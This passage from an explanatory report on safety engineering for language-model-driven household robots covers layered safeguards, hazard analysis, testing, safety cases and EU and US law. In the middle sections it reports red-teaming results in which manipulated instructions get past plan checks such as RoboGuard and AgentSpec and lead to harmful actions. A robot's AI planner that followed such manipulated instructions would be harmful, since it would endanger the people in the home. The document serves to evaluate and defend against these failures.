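Bensalem and colleagues argue that safety needs all three layers because the information they check becomes available at different times. A check of the request can't take into account who will be in the corridor ten minutes later. This argument is convincing, but their stronger claim that no design with fewer layers is enough is partly a matter of definition. They would count a single program that made the three checks in sequence as three layers with hidden boundaries.

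Each layer has a contract that defines what it guarantees under certain assumptions. The user layer assumes that the person giving the instruction is authorised. The operational layer assumes what the user layer guarantees, and the functional layer assumes what the operational layer guarantees.

For illustration, Bensalem and colleagues give the three layers success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. They calculate the probability that all three guarantees hold in several ways:

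| Calculation | What engineers have to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 | Each layer's success rate | 0.770 |
| 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | Each layer's success rate, and that failures are independent | 0.787 |
| 0.770 + 3 × 0.02 | Also how often each pair of layers fails together | 0.830 |
| 0.830 − 0.004 | Also how often all three fail together | 0.826 |
| 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | How often each layer succeeds when the earlier ones have | 0.857 |

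The first result is the worst case, in which no two layers fail on the same task and their failure rates add up to 23%. It is also the most practical, because engineers can calculate it without knowing how the failures are related.

The figure of 0.830 that Bensalem and colleagues call a lower bound is an upper bound, because the formula leaves out the last correction, and that omission can only make the result too high. The exact value is 0.826.

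The last two rows should also agree, since both are exact formulas for the same probability. They differ because the invented inputs contradict each other. If the operational layer succeeds in 94% of the cases where the user layer has succeeded, the two must fail together in 4.3% of all cases, not 2%.

The care-home robot counts as safe only if all three layers hold, because each guards against something different. Shared failures therefore reduce the number of unsafe tasks, since two layers that fail on the same task make one task unsafe instead of two. Shared failures have the opposite effect in the hot-pan example, where both safeguards guard against the same burn and the child is in danger only when they fail together. A household robot has both arrangements, so engineers have to work out which safeguards can replace each other before they put any numbers into a formula.

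The three-layer calculation shows why one weak layer is a serious problem. If the operational layer's success rate falls to 0.75, the first result drops from 0.770 to 0.62. Raising the other two layers' success rates to 0.99 brings that result back up to only 0.73. For example, even a very good limit on arm force does not keep the robot out of a room it should not enter.

The values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 are estimates rather than measurements. Bensalem and colleagues base the first partly on AgentSpec, which prevented every hazardous action in its designers' tests with simulated robots, and they therefore describe 0.95 as conservative. But in Wang and colleagues' tests with deliberately manipulated instructions, 35.6% still led to harmful outcomes with AgentSpec in place. Even if the probability of meeting every guarantee on a task were 0.857, a robot doing 30 tasks a day would break at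 least one guarantee on about four of them.

Real estimates would also be difficult to obtain. Bensalem and colleagues note that the steps of a language model's plan depend on each other, which rules out the usual statistical methods. If several layers use the same language model, one fault may affect all of them. The estimates also no longer hold when the manufacturer changes the model, which can happen without anyone noticing. In Yang's tests, a provider used a different version of one model to answer 50 of the 112 batches of requests sent to it.

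### The benefit depends on who gives the instructions

Combining RoboGuard's results for plain and adversarial requests in different proportions gives very different benefits.

| Share of harmful requests that are adversarial | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard | Reduction | Prevented per 1,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.3% | 2.3% | 40-fold | 900 |
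| One in a hundred | 2.2% | 0.22% | 10-fold | 20 |
| None | 1.3% | 0.2% | 6.5-fold | 11 |

For the middle row, the calculation without RoboGuard is 0.99 × 1.3% + 0.01 × 92.3% = 2.2%. With RoboGuard it is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 2.3% = 0.22%.

A robot in a hotel lobby, where strangers may try to trick it for fun, faces conditions closer to those in the first row than a robot in a family home does. The tenfold figure is also very uncertain. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* gives standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.2 percentage points for the plain requests. If both averages were off by one standard deviation in opposite directions, the reduction could be anything from about twofold to nearly 150-fold.

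The measured benefit also depends on the test. Wang and colleagues found that RoboGuard reduced harmful outcomes from 47.7% to 23.85% of manipulated instructions in their simulated household. That is a twofold reduction, while RoboGuard's designers reported a 40-fold one. The two tests used different robots, tasks and attacks, so the results don't contradict each other. But a manufacturer that used the 40-fold figure in a risk estimate for a home could underestimate the risk by a factor of 20.

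### Why an attack success rate is not a probability of harm

The figure of 2.3% is an attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that succeeded. It gives no information about how often people make such attempts. To get from this rate to injuries, engineers need at least two more numbers:

injuries from attacks per 1,000 hours = attempts per 1,000 hours × attack success rate × probability that a successful attack injures someone.

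Suppose strangers try to misuse the hotel robot 100 times in 1,000 hours, and one in ten successful attacks injures someone. An attack success rate of 2.3% then leads to an average of 0.23 injuries. The same rate leads to no injuries in a home where nobody attacks the robot, but the family still faces the full risk of injuries unrelated to attacks, such as those caused by a planner that mishandles a harmless request.

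Attack "success rates" can also differ in whether they count instructions that get past a safeguard or instructions that lead to harm. In Wang and colleagues' test, 82% of the manipulated instructions got past RoboGuard's check, but only about 24% led to the harmful outcome. The first figure alone would make RoboGuard look almost useless, but Wang and colleagues think its replanning steered the robot away from harm even when it hadn't detected the violation at first.

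An average over attacks also ignores severity. RoboGuard's benchmark includes finding the most harmful place to detonate a bomb, knocking a shelf onto someone and secretly watching a person. Each counts equally in the final percentage, so a safeguard that stopped all the spying and none of the bombings would score the same as one that did the reverse.

Finally, the attack success rate usually covers only the planner and its check. If a manipulated planner tells the robot to drive into someone, a laser scanner may still stop the robot. The scanner lowers the probability that a successful attack injures someone, but does not change the attack success rate.

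### Do safeguards encourage riskier use?

All these calculations assume that people use the robot the same way with or without safeguards. But parents who have repeatedly watched it stop for their toddler may start leaving the two alone together, and a manufacturer might let the robot drive faster once it has a better scanner.

Economists and psychologists have studied risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when one feels safer, mostly in traffic. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws did reduce deaths, and they found no clear evidence that drivers who wore belts became more dangerous to other people.

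So riskier use may take away some of a safeguard's benefit, but it would be wrong to assume that it cancels out all of it. The effect could be larger for household robots than for cars, because a reckless driver can be hurt in the crash, while an adult who trusts the robot too much may be at work when it takes away a grandmother's walking frame.

The effect of giving a robot more risky tasks depends on how well its safeguards work. With the invented figures in the hot pan example, the planner would have to propose about 70 times as many dangerous actions before the robot was as dangerous as one without safeguards. Families are unlikely to change their habits that much. But if a plan check only halves harmful outcomes, as RoboGuard did in Wang and colleagues' test, giving the robot twice as many risky tasks would cancel the benefit.

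The worst case is a safeguard that leads people to trust the robot with hazards the safeguard doesn't cover. A family that sees the robot's scanner stop it for a toddler may conclude that the robot is careful in general. If they then let it tidy the bathroom unattended, the scanner won't prevent it from throwing away their medicine.

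## Analysing, testing and approving the whole system

Testing the scanner would not reveal the danger to the medicine in the bathroom, because the scanner works as it should. To find problems like this, engineers have to analyse the robot together with its safeguards, the home and the people in it. They then test the complete robot and write down why they consider it safe enough for a particular use. In some cases, an outside body also has to assess the robot before it can be sold.

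### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Older methods of hazard analysis identify parts that can fail and how those failures might combine. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, also covers accidents in which nothing fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars as designed, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks had removed them.

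STPA has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them.
2. Describe the control structure, meaning who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the circumstances in which each command, or its absence, would lead to a hazard.
4. Work out why that might happen, and write requirements to prevent it.

For the household robot, the losses could be that someone is injured or falls ill (L-1), that someone can no longer get around (L-2), or that someone loses property (L-3). The four example hazards then look like this:

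| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The robot is moving towards a person and is too close to stop in time | L-1 | The robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person |
| H-2: The robot holds or has left a hot object within a child's reach | L-1 | The robot must keep hot objects out of children's reach |
| H-3: The robot has put medicine where its owner can't get it back | L-1, L-3 | The robot must leave medicine where its owner can get it |
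| H-4: The robot has left a walking frame out of its owner's reach | L-1, L-2 | The robot must leave the frame within its owner's reach |

Each constraint states the opposite of its hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise against using "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because a description like "the robot moves unsafely" doesn't specify what to prevent.

The control structure includes people and companies as well as software:

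| Controller | Commands | Information it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Requests, approvals, emergency stop | What they see, and the robot's messages |
| Planner | Sequence of actions | The request and the world model |
| Plan check | Accept or reject | The plan, the rules and the world model |
| Motion limit | Slow down or stop | Distance readings |
| Manufacturer | Software updates, new rules | Fault reports and complaints |

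Just writing this down can expose a gap. For example, if the robot reports collisions to the manufacturer but not the items it throws away, the manufacturer may never learn that it needs a rule about throwing away medicine.

In the third step, engineers consider four ways a command can lead to a hazard. The table applies them to a stop command from the motion limit and to the planner's command to put down the hot pan.

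| | Stop | Put down the pan |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Someone steps into the robot's path and it drives on (H-1) | The robot keeps holding the pan as a child walks up to it (H-2) |
| Given in the wrong situation | The robot freezes beside a child with the pan in its gripper (H-2) | The robot leaves the pan at the front edge of a low table (H-2) |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The robot starts braking when it is already too close (H-1) | The robot puts the pan down before the child has moved away from the counter (H-2) |
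| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The robot moves off with the person still in front of it (H-1), or stays halted and never brings the frame back (H-4) | The gripper opens before the pan is standing firmly (H-2) |

The stop column shows how a safeguard's own commands can be dangerous, which is easy to overlook in an analysis of the planner alone.

STPA assumes the worst case. Leveson and Thomas list a dangerous command even when a safeguard would probably block it, since the safeguard may fail or not suit the situation. STPA therefore produces a list of things to prevent, without probabilities. Engineers need this list before they can do calculations like those in the previous section, because they can't estimate the probability of hazards they haven't identified.

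### An accident in which every part works

The last step of STPA traces a dangerous command back to its causes. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) does this for the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration produced a false touchdown signal, so the software recorded that the craft was on the ground and switched off the engines. According to Leveson and Thomas, it was still 40 metres up. Such false signals were normal for those sensors, but the software requirements didn't mention them.

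Something similar could happen at home. Suppose a woman is asleep in her armchair with her walking frame an arm's length away. The robot is heading to its charger and can only get there by passing between the chair and the frame.

1. The motion limit keeps the robot at least 0.5 m from people. The gap is too narrow for that, so the robot stops.
2. The planner receives the reason for the stop and proposes moving the frame to the far wall.
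3. The plan check has a rule against moving a mobility aid that someone is using. The world model correctly records that nobody is touching the frame, so the check accepts the plan.
4. The robot moves the frame carefully, passes the woman at the required distance and goes to charge.
5. She wakes up, reaches for the frame and falls.

Every component met its specification and would pass if tested alone, but the specifications were flawed. One defined "using" as "touching", and none made any part of the robot responsible for putting the frame back. The motion limit even helped cause the fall, because without it the robot would have squeezed past and left the frame alone.

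The analysis leads to requirements such as these:

- The robot must treat a mobility aid as in use unless its owner has said otherwise.
- If it moves one, it must put it back within reach before it leaves the room, and call someone if it can't.
- If the only way past is to move the frame, it must wait, even if its battery runs down.

Engineers can test all three with a dummy in a chair.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, so this claim calls for some caution. The analysis also depends on someone thinking of circumstances such as a sleeping owner and a narrow gap.

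### An analysis of a learned drone controller

Machine learning makes STPA harder because analysts need to divide the system into parts. In every study that *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed, the smallest unit analysed was a whole component. A vision-language-action model may be a single component that covers everything from the camera image to the robot's movement.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, got around this by dividing up the task instead of the network. They trained a neural network in simulation to fly a small delivery drone through a forest, then analysed take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing separately. For obstacle avoidance they found all four kinds of dangerous command, such as dodging too late or dodging when nothing was there. They then looked for the conditions that caused them. In front of a single tree with no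 wind, the drone succeeded in all 20 runs. With a cluster of three trees it succeeded in 90%. Wind had a larger effect:

| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Most failures happened because the drone dodged too weakly or too strongly. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that it was safe to use in wind of up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in its training.

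That conclusion goes too far. If the 95% stands for 19 successes in 20 runs, it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. Even in the runs without wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m. Those runs counted as successes because it didn't crash, although the analysis lists coming too close as a hazard. The breakdown by wind speed is still useful, since an average over all conditions would have hidden the wind speed at which the drone stops being reliable. Senczyszyn and colleagues planned extra training in wind but did not report its results.

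Other teams have applied STPA to robots that work directly with patients. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses it to find dangerous interactions between parts that each work correctly. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) uses it to list the mistakes a patient could make while a robot hands over medicine. Checking the robot's plan would catch few of these mistakes, because the plan to hand over the medicine is fine.

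### Safer design before more safeguards

ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machinery, sets an order for dealing with the hazards that an analysis finds. Designers first try to remove the hazard or make it milder by changing the machine. They then add protective devices for what is left, and rely on warnings and instructions only for the remainder. (The standard's terms differ slightly from those used here. As Obi and colleagues explain, it calls the hot pan itself the hazard, and a person's exposure to it a hazardous situation.)

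For the pan, the order could look like this:

| Step | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Safer design | A gripper that can't hold a pan | Nothing at the time of use |
| Protective device | A keep-out zone around the child | The robot detecting the child and the heat |
| Warning | "Keep children out of the kitchen" | Somebody reading and obeying it |

An instruction in the planner's prompt not to pick up hot pans doesn't count as safer design, because the robot can still pick one up if the planner fails to follow it.

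Narrowing the operational design domain, for instance by approving the robot for fewer tasks, is often part of the first step and can reduce risk more than adding another filter. In the earlier calculation, the planner proposed ten dangerous actions per 1,000 hours, and the plan check and motion limit sometimes missed the same child. Suppose the manufacturer can either add a third filter or remove tasks involving hot objects. The filter would miss 10% of dangerous actions, use the same world model and cause 50 more false stops. Removing the tasks would eliminate eight of the ten dangerous proposals and 60 of the 100 false stops. All these figures are invented.

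| Change | Dangerous actions carried out | Harmful false stops | Total per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Third filter | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| No hot objects | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The third filter makes the robot slightly more dangerous, because it can't detect a child who is missing from the world model and it stops the robot more often. Leaving out the hot objects works whether or not the robot detects anyone.

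But somebody still has to carry the pan. If that is an older woman with a tremor, the restriction may only shift the risk of a burn from the child to her. The manufacturer should count that risk too, although it won't show up in any test of the robot.

Test pilots routinely limit the conditions in which a system operates. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied STPA to a planned flight in which a neural network would steer an aircraft into formation behind another. A separate safety filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area. The flight would take place only in daylight and good visibility, within fixed altitudes and away from other traffic, with a pilot on board who could take over. The other aircraft could at first be simulated by a computer, then flown by a person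 in a simulator, and only later be real.

A household robot could start the same way, working first among dummies, then in an adults-only home with a supervisor, and near children only after a separate set of tests.

### A test programme

Engineers should test each safeguard alone first, since its faults are easiest to find that way. To test a plan check, they need harmful and harmless plans from the planner the robot will use, and they have to count both the harmful plans it misses and the harmless ones it refuses. To test a motion limit, they can measure the robot's stopping distance with the heaviest load on the most slippery floor, using a dummy the height of a toddler. They can test a fallback by triggering it at many moments in a task, as Sun and colleagues did with their humanoid.

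Tests of the complete robot have to measure what happens to people and objects, not just count refused requests. Zheng and colleagues propose judging a set of tests by the dangerous situations and known kinds of failure it covers. They also recommend testing close to the limits. If the fallback should take over when a child is 0.70 m away, trials at 0.65 and 0.75 m are more informative than trials at 3 m.

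The next step is to cause faults on purpose. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest blocking up to half of the sensor's field of view, delaying its data by up to five frames and making the motors respond late. For a household robot with a language model, the list should also include faults in the world model:

| Fault | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Delete a child from the world model | Stop for her anyway, using a separate sensor |
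| Stop updating the world model for ten seconds | Notice that the data are old and slow down |
| Label the medicine box "empty" | Put it aside, or ask before throwing it away |
| Make the plan check crash | Treat the plan as rejected |
| Cut the network connection | Put down what it is holding and wait |

The first fault is a direct test for common-cause failure, which tests of individual safeguards can't reveal.

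Finally, an ablation test switches off one safeguard at a time to measure how much it contributes. Suppose engineers stage the hot-pan situation 200 times in each configuration, with a dummy child and a cold pan that the software treats as hot. These results are invented:

| Switched off | Pan ended up within the dummy's reach |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 200 |
| Plan check | 4 of 200 |
| Motion limit | 6 of 200 |
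| Both | 90 of 200 |

The last row shows that each safeguard compensated when the other was removed. Without that row, someone might conclude that neither matters much, because the differences among the first three rows are small and could be chance. Engineers therefore need to remove safeguards in pairs as well as individually, and repeat the test for the other hazards. With the medicine box, for example, switching off the motion limit would probably change nothing. They should also run harmless tasks in every configuration, because a safeguard that prevents little and often stops the robot may not be worth keeping.

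### What a test without failures proves

In the test on a real robot described earlier, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful prompts. To find the highest failure rate p that is compatible with n trials and no failures, at 95% confidence, engineers solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

With no failures in 35 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 8.2%. A safeguard that failed 8.2% of the time would still pass all 35 independent trials about once in 20 attempts, so the test can't rule that rate out. The 5.7% failure rate that another team later measured is therefore consistent with the earlier result.

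For small failure rates, the answer is close to 3 ÷ n. The table shows how many trials engineers need, including when one trial fails.

| To show a failure rate below | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Engineers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding trials after each failure until the results are good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

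If a robot fails once in every thousand requests, a family that makes 30 requests a day would have a failure about once a month. To show that the robot fails less than once in ten years of use at this rate, engineers would need about 330,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester words each of seven harmful requests in five ways, and the wording makes no difference to the safeguard. The 35 trials then count as only seven independent trials, and the limit rises from 8% to 35%. The trials must also resemble real use. Thousands of successful trials in a tidy laboratory kitchen are weak evidence of how the robot will perform in a home with a dog and toys on the floor.

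Testing alone can't show that a very rare accident is rare enough. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional testing of an autonomous aircraft could take hundreds of billions of hours. So engineers have to combine tests with other evidence, such as proofs about simple components and a design that removes some hazards. Calculated failure rates can also mislead. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

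### What to test again after a change

A test result applies to the robot as it was when it was tested. But Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers may not have to verify the whole system again after an update if they can show that the new component meets every guarantee the rest of the system relies on. As with Wan and colleagues' proof, this is easier to show for a guarantee about collisions than for a guarantee that the robot will never discard anything important.

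| Change | What engineers should test again | What they may be able to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The plan check with the new model's plans, the action formats, false stops, the complete robot | Stopping distances, if the planner can't bypass the motion limit |
| Prompt or written rules | The same, plus every safeguard that uses those rules | Stopping distances |
| Sensor, or its position | Detection of people and objects, distance errors, motion limit, fallback, the complete robot | Tests of the plan check that used written scenes |
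| Site or users | The map, braking on the new floors, stairs, who may give instructions, the complete robot on site | Tests of the hardware |

The action formats are on the list because a mismatch can make a plan check return errors instead of verdicts, as happened with RoboGuard. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the manufacturer also needs a fixed version or advance notice of changes to know when to test. The manufacturer should keep some test situations hidden from its developers, who will otherwise gradually tune the robot to the test.

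A new model can also make old safeguards inadequate by being more capable. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI in general and derives the rule that if a model's abilities exceed what its safeguards were set up for, the operator must either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. If an update let the household robot open childproof containers, for example, the manufacturer could block that ability until it had tested the robot with medicine and cleaning products.

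### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. *From bits to atoms* lists it among the core methods for robots controlled by AI. For one hazard, it might contain the following:

- **Claim.** In homes without children under six, the robot causes a serious burn less than once in ten million hours.
- **Argument.** The robot can't pick up pans. It carries hot drinks only in a closed cup, and the motion limit keeps the cup away from people until the robot has stopped.
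- **Evidence.** Measurements of the gripper, leak tests of the cup, the failure rate of the safety controller, and trials of the complete robot with deliberate faults.
- **Assumptions.** The family uses the cup supplied, and young children don't visit.
- **Reasons to reopen the case.** A new gripper, a new sensor, a burn or a near miss.

Writing the argument down is useful because other people can then challenge it. A reviewer would probably first question the assumption about visiting children, because many people without small children have grandchildren. The manufacturer then has to test with children present, find a way for the robot to detect them, or give up the claim.

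A safety case can also become paperwork that justifies a decision already made. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Having reviewers who are independent of the manufacturer helps, as does including failed tests in the document as well as successful ones.

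### Who has to do what

Four parties usually share the work, although one company may fill several of the roles.

| Party | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Publish the model's limits and known failures, keep versions stable, announce changes |
| Robot maker | Analyse the hazards, build and test the safeguards, define the operational design domain, maintain the safety case |
| Integrator | Map the site, set local rules and permissions, test the robot there |
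| Operator | Keep to the approved uses, answer the robot's questions, report accidents and near misses |

The operator in a care home is the company that runs it, but in a private home it is the family, who have no safety training and may not realise they have a role. The robot maker therefore can't leave much to them. It can't leave much to the model developer either, since Google DeepMind, for instance, tells users of its robot planner not to use it for safety-critical work. Lindahl (2025) reports that the researchers behind the chatbot tests described earlier want regular risk assessments before AI systems control real robots. The robot maker is in the best position to do these assessments because it has access to all the parts.

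Two parties can easily leave a task undone because each assumes the other will do it. Suppose a grandmother moves in with her walking frame. The robot maker has provided a setting for mobility aids and assumes the family will switch it on. The family assumes the robot will recognise the frame. A simple remedy is for the robot to ask about new residents and refuse to move anything that looks like a mobility aid until someone answers.

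### The law in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation excludes some electrical household appliances, so the maker of a household robot first has to check whether it applies. The EU has recognised ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, under the directive, which suggests that these robots count as machinery.

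Under the regulation, manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. But an independent organisation, called a notified body, has to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour before they are sold. The same applies when such a system is built into a machine, although the assessment then covers only that system.

Whether this rule applies therefore depends largely on which part of the robot performs the safety function. If a conventional laser scanner stops the robot for people, the rule doesn't apply to the scanner, and the language model that plans the housework isn't a safety component just because it is on board. If a neural network has to recognise a child and stop the robot, the rule may well apply. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before sale, so a cautious manufacturer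 would ask a notified body early.

The regulation also requires autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space, which amounts to a legal duty to define an operational design domain and enforce it. These machines must record data on safety-related decisions, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. A company that later makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part affected. A modification is substantial if it is unplanned, adds a hazard or increases a risk, and requires significant new protection. An integrator that swaps the planner and has to redesign the safeguards could therefore take on these duties.

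Until this summer, high-risk AI in machinery was also due to come under the AI Act's detailed requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Omnibus amends both laws and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The move exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI, as the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. In principle, manufacturers no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the Act. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models still apply to the company that supplies the language model.

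The change removes duplicate procedures, but robot makers still have to show that their products are safe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing about the provisional agreement in May, noted that the level of health and safety protection is meant to stay equivalent. Until there are specific standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers could use those developed for the AI Act, but they would still have to assess the risks using current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

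### The law in the United States

American law relies much more on measures taken after a robot is sold. No federal agency has to approve the safety of an ordinary household robot before sale, although a robot sold to treat or assist patients may count as a medical device and need clearance. Voluntary standards partly make up for this, and retailers or insurers may require robots to meet them.

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. The commission can then seek a recall, and injured people can sue. This works reasonably well for a gripper that crushes fingers, because the injury is easy to trace to the product. It works less well for the walking frame, because the hospital will record that an elderly woman fell at home, and perhaps nobody will ask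 where the robot had put the frame.
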